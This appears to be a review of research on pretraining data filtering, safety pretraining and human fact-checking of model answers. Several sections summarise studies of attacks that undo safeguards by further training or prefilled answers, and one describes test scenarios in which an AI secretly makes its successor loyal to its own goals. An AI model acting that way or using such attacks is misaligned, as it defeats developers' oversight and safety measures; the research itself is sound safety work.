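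In another experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a meaningless string, so that Wikipedia became something like "7dsjuj3a-olp0", and the average score was again 56.7. This casts doubt on the obvious explanation, that the model learned which sites are reliable. It could still have learned that documents with a certain string were reliable. Or the labels may only have helped it sort documents into groups, without giving it any information about quality. The team leaves both possibilities open.

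Starting a prompt with a real web address affects the finished model's answers. On a set of common-sense questions, the labelled model got 60.9 per cent right when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, 54.7 per cent with no address and 53.6 per cent with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The model had learned to link addresses with kinds of text, but this helps only if someone supplies a suitable address. The result doesn't show that the model relies less on claims from 4chan when the prompt has no address.

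Ordinary models, trained without labels, can often identify the better of two sources, but they don't consistently act on it. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models documents about invented subjects, such as a government agency, each with a supposed web address. In one task, the only document that answered the question was an unreliable one, such as a piece of fan fiction. The instructions were to ignore untrustworthy sources and to answer "I don't know" if necessary. OpenAI's o3 repeated the unreliable answer at least 99 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it still failed in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the source.

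The models did much better when a reliable source contradicted the unreliable one. When an encyclopedia article gave the agency's budget as $11 billion and a piece of fan fiction gave $9.5 billion, o3 gave the encyclopedia's figure about 97 per cent of the time. So the models do distinguish between sources, but they often still copy a bad one when nothing better is available. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest the weakness comes partly from pre-training on text without source labels, and propose metadata conditioning as a possible remedy.

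*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) measured these preferences more precisely in 13 open models. Schuster, Gautam and Markert gave each model two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or product, and recorded how adding invented sources changed the probability of each answer. Most models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users.

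Repetition reversed the models' preference for the government over a social media user. When the researchers included the user's table twice, under the same username, all 13 models favoured it over the government's. When they included it once but attributed it to two users, the models still favoured the government. The effect therefore came from the extra copy of the text, and the number of people behind the claim mattered little. Telling models to consider credibility and disregard repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't remove it. The researchers had more success when they fine-tuned one small model to answer the same way with and without the repeated table and also instructed it to consider the sources. This cut the effect of repetition by 79 per cent when a government source competed with repeated text that had no source.

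Both studies put the sources in the prompt, so they don't show how a model weighs sources during training. Research on how often facts appear in training data suggests that repetition has a similar effect during training. If so, a source label may do little to offset a rumour repeated on hundreds of pages. Schuster and colleagues also point out that the usual ranking of sources can be wrong, since outside interests can capture institutions and a marginalised individual can be more credible than the official account.

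## What does filtering do to harmful outputs?

Filtering can keep a model from learning specific dangerous facts, and outsiders then find it hard to put those facts back. It is much less reliable for changing how a model behaves. In some experiments, models trained only on inoffensive text were easier to misuse than models trained on unfiltered text.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used this distinction between knowledge and behaviour to explain why earlier results seemed to conflict. A model learns a precise scientific fact from a few documents, which a developer can remove. Rudeness, or a willingness to help with a crime, doesn't depend on any particular fact. They present this explanation as speculation, but most later results fit it.

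### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without biology text that might help someone make a biological weapon. They then tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions by subject experts on topics related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves.

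Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a Llama model extracted from papers on the risky subjects. More than 90 per cent of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass without further checks. In a test, this search missed only about 2 per cent of the risky documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The second stage therefore runs flagged documents through a small classifier trained to tell risky biology from other text. Building and running both stages added 0.83 per cent to the computing power used for training.

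A model can score 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers made two versions that are harder to exploit. For the first, they removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. For the second, they never showed the model the options together, and compared the probability it assigned to each one. Guessing scores 25 per cent on both versions.

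| Filter in main stage → final stage | Risky biology, options shown | Risky biology, options scored separately | MMLU | Average of MMLU and three other general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Terms only → terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Terms only → both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages → both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

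When each option was scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. They stayed well above chance when the prompt listed the options, but this may reflect general strategies for multiple-choice tests more than knowledge of biology. Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability.

The main result is that filtering is harder to undo than earlier safeguards, which were added after pre-training and typically failed within a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 24,453 papers about the risky subjects, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the models still resisted the attack. Circuit breaking, one of the best post-training methods, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the same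 training didn't change the filtered models' scores on risky biology.

The attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs, so a determined attacker could easily train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good training text would be harder. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

Filtering gave no protection when the information was in the prompt. The filtered models did well on 1,000 new questions when each came with a paper's abstract that contained the answer. A chatbot that can search the web could find such text. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied text at once.

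They also tried teaching the model falsehoods. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the risky papers with errors, some subtle and some blatant, and the researchers added the rewritten papers to the last stage of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and training on the false papers often raised scores on risky biology. The researchers suspect these papers made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better. They also think the model formed no coherent false belief because the errors were invented separately for each paper. This fits Krestnikov's finding that a consistent false rule misleads a model more than scattered errors do.

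### What a 33 per cent reduction means

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that filtering lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. They call this a 33 per cent reduction, although the score fell by only 2.9 points. The larger figure counts only the part of the score above the 25 per cent that guessing would give:

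remaining share = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The model lost about 33 per cent of its lead over guessing. Measuring the loss this way is reasonable because a model that knew nothing would still score 25, but it makes a small change look large when the original model knew little. If the model either knew an answer or guessed evenly among the four options, then by these scores it knew about 11.6 per cent of the answers before filtering and 7.7 per cent after. Both scores have a margin of 0.4 points, and if each were off by that much, the loss could be from 25 to 41 per cent.

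By the same formula, the two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 43 per cent of the accuracy above chance when the answer options were shown and about 93 per cent when they were scored separately. The models and questions differ, so these figures don't fairly rank the two filters, but they show how much the result depends on the test.

Chen and colleagues found no significant loss from filtering on general knowledge, code, prose or harmless chemistry and biology. They also found that a classifier's test score does not always predict how well it filters training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of harmful content, was best at sorting AI-written test documents. But when they used it as a second check after a smaller trained classifier, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained with no filtering. They suspect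 that real web pages differ too much from the test documents. They left it to future work to find out whether further training could restore the lost knowledge.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Deleting whole documents wastes useful text. An article about water-saving farming may mention *E. coli* and salmonella in one sentence, and a document filter has to keep all of it or none. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

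A small classifier uses the words on both sides of each token to identify medical tokens, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. The researchers then either leave the medical tokens in place but don't train the model to predict them, or replace them with a blank marker. The model still trains on the rest of the document. In tests on models with 521 million parameters, when token filtering and document filtering reduced the models' ability to predict medical text equally, token filtering reduced their ability to predict biology text less.

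To express the effect, they asked how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

slowdown = computing power used with filtering / computing power needed without it

In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing medical tokens slowed learning of medical text about 7,000-fold, and removing documents slowed it about 30-fold. An unfiltered model could therefore match the token-filtered one on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the training. The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of larger models.

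The figure doesn't mean that the model knew 7,000 times less medicine. On two sets of medical exam questions, both kinds of filtering brought scores close to chance, so those tests could show little of the gap between 30 and 7,000. The difference was clearer in written answers to common health questions, which Claude Sonnet 4 judged correct at most a tenth as often with token filtering as without filtering. Document filtering reduced correctness less.

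Filtering out medical knowledge didn't by itself teach the models to admit that they lacked it. One filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and others gave coherent but false answers. A developer who filters out a subject should therefore expect hallucinations about it, unless later training teaches the model to decline to answer.

Rathi and Radford found that this later training can work when they trained the models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests. The model trained with blank markers refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. They think the task is easy for a token-filtered model, which only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't. The same models were worse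 at distinguishing one medical field from another, so this training wouldn't let a developer permit questions on neurology and refuse those on infectious disease.

### When harmless text implies a harmful answer

A filter for harmful statements can leave behind the facts that imply them. To study this, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects in *Beyond Safe Data*. They counted "Drug B leads to heart failure" as safe, because patients need to know about side effects, and "Heart failure can be caused by drug B" as harmful, because it answers someone who wants to hurt a person. They trained small models on different versions of the text and taught them to refuse harmful requests. They then attacked the models by writing the start of the answer for them, or by training them further on harmless data.

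| Treatment of the training text | Attacks that worked, answer started | Attacks that worked, further training |
|---|---|---|
| Remove harmful statements | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite harmful statements with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Remove harmful statements and add safety reflections | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The filtered model had never read the harmful statements, but it could often produce them by reversing the safe ones. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both attack rates close to zero but cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent. Safety reflections kept accuracy at 75.0 per cent. These are short labels, "Safe" or "Unsafe", inserted at regular intervals so that the model learns to judge text as it writes.

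Filtering knowledge should therefore work best where the remaining text doesn't imply the missing facts, and *Deep Ignorance* may have succeeded partly because its term search removed so much of the surrounding biology. Reflections also made attacks less successful against a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on real web text, so they help outside the artificial world.

### Why removing toxic text can backfire

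A model needs no expert knowledge to produce insults and slurs, and it may learn to avoid them better if it has read many of them. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on the same amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes. The table gives average toxicity, scored from 0 to 100 by an automatic tool, on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts.

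| Treatment after pre-training | ToxiGen: clean text → 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts: clean text → 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 → 49.5 | 31.2 → 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 → 29.1 | 31.0 → 24.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 → 27.5 | 29.7 → 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 → 16.3 | 24.8 → 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 → 2.6 | 13.3 → 7.1 |

Without treatment, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained only on clean text. With every treatment in the table, it was less toxic. This was true even of ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, though the gain was only about two points. A 10 per cent share of 4chan data generally helped more than larger shares.

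A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in its internal activity, but it has more concepts than independent directions, so the directions overlap. The researchers call this entanglement and measure it, for each concept, as the largest overlap with any other, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. In a tiny test model, a concept's entanglement fell as the concept made up more of the training data. So if toxicity is rare in the training text, steering a model away from it probably disturbs unrelated concepts too.

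Strong steering, however, damaged the 4chan model's general text prediction more than the clean model's. Medium steering of the 4chan model did about as much damage as strong steering of the clean one. At those settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). The case for keeping toxic text is therefore stronger when steering is light than when it is heavy.

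### Teaching better behaviour during pre-training

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested different replacements for harmful training text. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave them all similar post-training, including examples of refusals. After this, even the model trained on unfiltered text complied with only 1.6 per cent of harmful requests. The researchers then trained the models on school maths problems, unrelated to safety, and repeated the harmful requests. In the table, each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above.

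| Pre-training text | Harmful requests that succeeded after maths training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Plus unsafe text rewritten to explain the harm | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 23.0% |
| Plus warning markers, used to steer answers | 8.3% |

Filtering alone gave slightly worse results than no filtering. Maini and colleagues think a model never trained on unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. Their rewriting kept the information but changed the setting, for example by turning a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The markers in the last row flag unsafe passages during training. When the trained model generates text, a program repeatedly drops the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to a marker.

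A five-point rise could be chance, but a later experiment by some of the same researchers had a similar result. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they added the rewritten text and refusals to a training set of only safe text: from the start, after 20 or 60 per cent of training, or never. Before post-training, the model trained without them was the least safe. With ordinary text generation, adding them after 20 or 60 per cent of training usually gave the safest models, while steering by markers worked best when the markers were present from the start. Adding the material later also meant that models trained on less of it, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate, but more of it didn't consistently make a model safer.

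Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether stories and articles about dangerous AI make models behave like the AI they describe. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text from which a word filter had removed most discussion of AI by dropping about 9 per cent of documents. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus AI-written documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

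The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The added documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions but not the second.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
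|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped here, but adding good examples helped far more, even in situations that the added documents didn't cover. The advantage lasted through post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the finished model with good examples made misaligned choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary one. Adding the documents only in a short extra stage at the end of pre-training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. Average scores across seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 points, though one model lost 11 points on school science questions.

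These results show which action a model selects when answering a written question. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent, so the ordinary model's 45 per cent may reflect the lack of a clear tendency more than anything it learned from science fiction. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that such questions are simplistic and that their models are too weak for realistic tasks. They also found that the good examples didn't prevent the wider misalignment that can follow training on narrowly harmful data.

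After post-training, the model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. This resembles the 4chan result and again suggests that post-training can use bad examples to teach a model what to avoid.

### The same tools can censor

Methods that remove knowledge of viruses from a model can also remove knowledge of a massacre. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, and they call pre-training filtering the most fundamental of these methods. It is also the most demanding, because the censor needs control of the training process and a great deal of computing power. That mostly limits it to large developers and the governments that can give them orders.

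Their evidence that this already happens comes largely from China. They cite a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese companies filter out "problematic" information and compile lists of politically sensitive keywords. The Communist Party's newspaper has also worked on a collection of approved text for training. Censorship can also affect models whose developers don't intend it. Western models withhold some information when users write in Simplified Chinese, apparently because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the text available in it.

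Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, because models without safeguards would help criminals and terrorists. They also discuss the reply that governments have simpler means of censorship, such as banning foreign models, and that courts and laws protect speech in democracies. But courts and laws protect speech only if the state is willing and able to enforce them, so they offer little help when the state is the censor. They therefore recommend that developers disclose their training data and methods, at least to independent auditors, that researchers build tests for missing information, and that users have competing models to choose from.

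The experiments on dangerous knowledge both strengthen and weaken the objection. O'Brien and colleagues count resistance to retraining as a success, but the same resistance would make it harder to restore knowledge that a censor had removed. Missing knowledge is also harder to notice than a refusal, because the model may fill the gap with a fluent falsehood, as the medical models did. On the other hand, a model that can use dangerous information in its prompt can also use text from a banned history book, if the user can get a copy.

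Publishing details of how developers filter training data would help outsiders tell a safety filter from a political one. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the leading developers who said they filtered harmful text had given precise details.

### Why falsehood is harder to remove than a subject

These filters work because the words on a page indicate its subject. A paper on altering viruses uses terms that seldom appear elsewhere, whether its claims are right or wrong. False claims have no distinctive vocabulary, so a filter that looked for the word "bixonimania" would remove the exposés along with the fake preprints.

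Removing every mention of an invented disease such as bixonimania might be acceptable, because very few true facts about it exist and a model trained without the word could learn to say that it didn't recognise it. But somebody would first have to know that the disease was fake and add it to the filter list. The same approach would be very harmful for vaccines, because a filter broad enough to catch the myths would also remove accurate medical information. The filtered model might repeat fewer myths but still give more false answers, because it would have to guess where it lacked the facts.

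The work on behaviour suggests adding text rather than removing it. A developer could attach corrections to pages that repeat a known myth, much as Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful pages, or add accurate pages on the same subject. Adding accurate pages wouldn't require finding every false one, but someone would still have to check the added pages. None of these experiments measured whether such additions make a model's ordinary factual statements more accurate.

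## How do people judge whether a model's answer is true?

People usually judge an answer by splitting it into claims, looking for evidence on each one and giving each a label such as "supported" or "false". They mostly agree with each other when they check a claim against a text in front of them, but even fact-checkers often disagree about whether a claim is true of the world. Raters with little time also overlook many errors in confident prose.

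Suppose a chatbot writes this about George Harrison: "His first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*, which was also the first by any of the Beatles. It came out in November 1969. He wrote the opening track on a train." A rater has to make several decisions before scoring even this short answer.

### Splitting the answer into claims

A rater first decides which parts of an answer make checkable claims. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating examples and hypotheticals as factual claims can penalise a model unfairly. The Harrison answer contains four checkable claims, two of them in its first sentence.

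Claim decomposition means splitting an answer into single statements that a rater can check separately. The best-known version comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. A language model drafted a list of the facts in each biography, and people corrected the list. Freelance fact-checkers then compared each fact with English Wikipedia. The score is

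FActScore = facts that the source supports / all facts in the answer

ChatGPT scored 58 per cent. Its sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40 per cent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict per sentence would often have hidden which facts were supported.

The formula gives every fact the same weight, so a wrong dose in a medical answer would lower the score no more than a wrong publication year. It also ignores what an answer leaves out, so a model can sometimes raise its score by including less in its answer. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, still weights every fact equally.

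Later methods mostly change how the splitting works. A rater can't check "It came out in November 1969" until someone replaces "it" with the album's name. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a model selects the verifiable part of a sentence, adds the missing context and works out how the parts relate before it splits them. But adding context can introduce errors, which would leave a rater checking a claim that the original model never made. *TriQua* (2026) found that VeriScore, a method from 2024, was the best of those compared at making claims stand alone, but that it sometimes added information that wasn't in the original text.

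### Checking a claim against a source

Min and colleagues' raters had to use Wikipedia. Other raters can search more widely, so they also have to decide which sources to trust. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had experts sort the sources that chatbots cited into six types, from primary documents to informal posts, and flag state-controlled media. The experts agreed well on both the source types and the flags. When checking claims, the raters also received the date of each answer, so that they wouldn't count later events against it.

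Good sources don't guarantee an accurate answer. Of the four models that Wilde and colleagues tested in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score for its sources, but 41 per cent of its answers contained at least one false claim. GPT-5.5 had a lower source score, but only 9 per cent of its answers did.

A narrower task, which researchers call attribution, is to check whether a particular document supports the text. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google formally defined this task in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). If P is the source and s is the statement, a rater asks whether it would be accurate to say "According to P, s".

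In one example, a chatbot says of Harrison, "he was 25 years old". The rater first has to expand this to "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out". A source that gives his birth date and the album's release date supports that statement, although the rater has to calculate his age from the dates.

The raters first judged whether they could understand the text without seeing the source, because raters who had the source tended to be too forgiving of vague wording. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported everything in the text, which failed if even one detail was unsupported.

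This test measures faithfulness to a source, and Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the source's quality to other tests. When they applied the test to news summaries, 99 per cent of the understandable summaries from a program that copied sentences passed, compared with 54 per cent of those written by journalists. A journalist's summary would fail if it added true information that wasn't in the article, as journalists may well do.

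Newer rating tools collect more detail. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) describes one in which raters select up to three sentences of evidence for each claim and give the claim a support score. If the source is too technical for them, they can tick "I'm Uncertain" instead of guessing.

### False, unsupported and disputed claims

Suppose a rater confirms that *Wonderwall Music* was Harrison's first solo album but finds that it came out in November 1968, so the date in the answer is false. The claim that it was the first solo album by any of the Beatles is disputed, because some people count Paul McCartney's 1967 score for the film *The Family Way*. The story about the train is unsupported, because no source mentions a train.

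Many rating schemes don't have a separate label for each of these. Min and colleagues used "Not-supported" for facts that Wikipedia either contradicts or doesn't mention. Wilde and colleagues told their raters to mark a claim "false" only if evidence clearly contradicts it and to mark everything else "true", including ambiguous and disputed claims. So the story about the train lowers the score under the first scheme and raises it under the second.

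| Claim | What the rater finds | Score for support in Wikipedia | Only clear contradictions count as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wonderwall Music* was Harrison's first solo album | Confirmed | Supported | True |
| It was the first by any of the Beatles | Disputed | Depends on Wikipedia's wording | True |
| It came out in November 1969 | Contradicted | Not supported | False |
| He wrote the opening track on a train | No evidence | Not supported | True |
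| **Share of claims that pass** | | **25% or 50%** | **75%** |

The answer as a whole fails under the second scheme because it contains a false claim, and it also fails the attribution test. If the model corrected the date, the answer would score 50 or 75 per cent for support in Wikipedia and would pass the second scheme with 100 per cent. It would still fail the attribution test because no source supports the story about the train.

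Merging the labels discards information that a developer needs, because a false claim calls for a correction and a disputed one calls for an account of the dispute. An unsupported claim may also be true. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 unsupported facts that ChatGPT had given about little-known people, and found support for three. Of 30 "Not-supported" facts they examined from PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web, 13 each contradicted a specific sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were errors that could be found only by reading the whole page, often because it didn't mention something it should have. Five were subjective, and three were the raters' mistakes.

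Scoring claims instead of whole answers can also change which model looks better. In Wilde and colleagues' results, 4.3 per cent of the claims in an average Opus 4.7 answer were false, compared with 3.6 per cent for Grok 4.3. But Grok made more claims per answer (19 against 17), and slightly more of its answers contained at least one false claim (43 per cent against 41).

If each claim had the same independent chance of being false, the share of answers with at least one false claim would be

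1 − (1 − false-claim rate)^(claims per answer)

For Opus 4.7 this gives 1 − 0.957^17, or about 53 per cent. The actual figure was 41 per cent, which suggests that errors cluster in some answers. These verdicts came from an AI judge that tended to reject claims experts accepted, so the true error rates may be lower for all the models.

### Why a supporting quote isn't enough

Raters work faster when the model shows its evidence. In 2021 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and collect quotes for its answers, as Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) describe in *WebGPT*. Raters compared two answers to the same question in seven steps:

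1. Check that the question makes sense.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy the references are.
4. Mark how well the evidence supports each claim, and whether the claim is relevant.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported or irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence.
7. Decide which answer is more useful overall.

Raters took about ten minutes to compare each pair of answers, although most steps were usually optional. They didn't have to do their own research, and they counted a claim as supported if it was common knowledge or had a reliable reference. OpenAI used only the final comparison for training, so the model was never trained directly on which claims raters had found unsupported.

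Nakano and colleagues warned that judging WebGPT's answers by the quotes it picks rewards the model for choosing quotes that raters will find convincing, even if they don't represent the evidence fairly. WebGPT also sometimes quoted very unreliable sources. When asked whether a dream and a wish would bring success, it answered that a wish could come true "by the power of thought".

DeepMind's GopherCite had to copy its quotes exactly. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote was enough to show that the answer was true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, 59 per cent of the answers passed both tests, but only 22 per cent were true.

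GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you "wings" and quoted the company's slogan as evidence. Raters marked this as supported, although their comments suggest they knew it wasn't literally true. Menick and colleagues point out that a correct answer would have been hard to support, because few articles explicitly deny the claim. A quote can also mislead by leaving out its context. In early 2024 a model could have quoted a preprint's description of bixonimania, and a rater who saw only the quote would have missed the signs elsewhere in the preprint that the disease was made up.

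Current models can easily copy text exactly, but they often quote too little to support their claims. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 medical questions and the relevant guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quote to 98 per cent of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37 per cent of them. For GPT-5.4, the quotes fully supported 76 per cent. Most of the other Opus claims had partial support, such as a quote that backed one detail of a sentence but not another. When the researchers looked for better quotes in the same guideline sections, they could fully support 85 per cent of the Opus claims. Most of the evidence was therefore available, but the model hadn't quoted enough of it.

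### How often raters agree

Percentages of agreement can be misleading when nearly every claim is true, because two careless raters who always chose "true" would agree completely. Researchers therefore correct for chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha has the same two reference points and can handle more than two raters.

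*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how much correcting for chance agreement matters. Scientists judged whether individual criticisms in peer reviews, some written by people and some by AI, were correct. Pairs of scientists gave the same verdict on 86 per cent of the criticisms, but kappa was only 0.28. The formula for kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 80 per cent agreement, because the scientists judged most criticisms to be correct. For the AI-written criticisms, kappa was 0.47.

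In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two people checked 100 AI-written claims only against the passages the AI had cited. The table compares these results with those of the studies described above.

| Raters | What they judged | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | Whether a cited passage supports a claim | 94% | 0.81 |
| Trained full-time raters | Whether a source supports a whole text | 88–92% | 0.69–0.79 |
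| Freelance fact-checkers | Whether Wikipedia supports a claim | 88–96% | Not reported |
| Fact-checking experts | Whether a claim in a news answer is true | Not reported | 0.39 |
| Scientists | Whether a criticism of a paper is correct | 86% | 0.28 |

The studies used different material and measures, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but agreement was highest where raters had a fixed text to check against. Nakano and colleagues had expected this, because it is easier to give clear instructions for judging whether a source supports a claim than for judging whether the claim is true. Their own raters agreed only 73 per cent of the time, but their task was to choose the better of two whole answers.

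The experts in *NewsBench* disagreed mainly about how strict to be. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say that the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts could find the same government statements and still disagree about whether they were enough to count as "most states". In Min and colleagues' study, about 70 per cent of disagreements likewise concerned claims open to debate, and about a fifth came from plain mistakes.

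Unclear writing also makes answers harder to judge. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked citations in AI-written reports and compared their verdicts with those of an AI rater. Many of the researchers couldn't tell what one system's claims meant. Excluding that system, they agreed with the AI rater 75 per cent of the time on whether a cited source fully supported a claim. In 85 per cent of all disagreements on this question, the AI had rated the claim as fully supported and the researcher hadn't.

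Crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, may be less reliable than other raters. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that crowd workers agreed with other human annotators less than language models did. But the comparison covered only 20 texts and tested general labelling, not fact-checking.

Agreement among raters also doesn't prove that they are right. Rashkin and colleagues compared their raters with experts on two of their tasks. Corrected for chance, agreement between raters and experts was 0.54 and 0.61, compared with 0.76 and 0.69 among the raters.

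### Limited time and confident style

Checking facts properly takes longer than most raters have. Min and colleagues paid raters about $4 per biography at $15 to $25 an hour, which implies 10 to 16 minutes each. A ChatGPT biography contained about 35 facts, so raters had less than half a minute per fact. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested AI help because, they write, people already find AI output difficult to check.

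Even experts miss some errors. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims in *NewsBench* that experts had marked true and the AI judge had marked false. In 60 per cent of cases, the AI was right or had found a real weakness. One answer, for example, said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

Raters in a hurry may judge an answer's truth by its tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer cautiously, assertively or in their normal style. Crowd workers then marked the factual errors, and the researchers themselves carefully checked some of the answers. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

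| Style | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, whereas the crowd workers found the fewest in them. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 20.3 and 24.6 per cent could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between the two groups of raters, but the researchers knew what they were testing, which may have influenced their judgements.

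Crowd workers were told to use Google or Wikipedia, but their pay suggests that they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair of answers for seven kinds of error. Their general impression of an answer also affected their verdicts. They were more likely to call an answer factually wrong when it was taken from a different question, even though its facts hadn't changed.

People who gave only an overall score paid even less attention to accuracy. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Assertive answers also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68. This matters for training because a reward model learns from overall preferences like these.

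A later experiment, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), found that confident wording in a model's explanation of its reasoning cut the odds that people noticed an error by about 39 per cent. The wording didn't change how much people said they trusted the explanation, so asking them about trust wouldn't have revealed the effect.

Citations can also sway people's choices. In *Search Arena* (2025), where users choose between answers from chatbots with web search, irrelevant citations raised an answer's appeal almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. But users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, preferred citations that supported the text. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people judging research answers preferred fewer citations from a wider range of sources, and marked answers down when the citations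 didn't match the reference list. Perhaps people look more closely at citations in research answers, or know the subject better.

### When a majority vote helps

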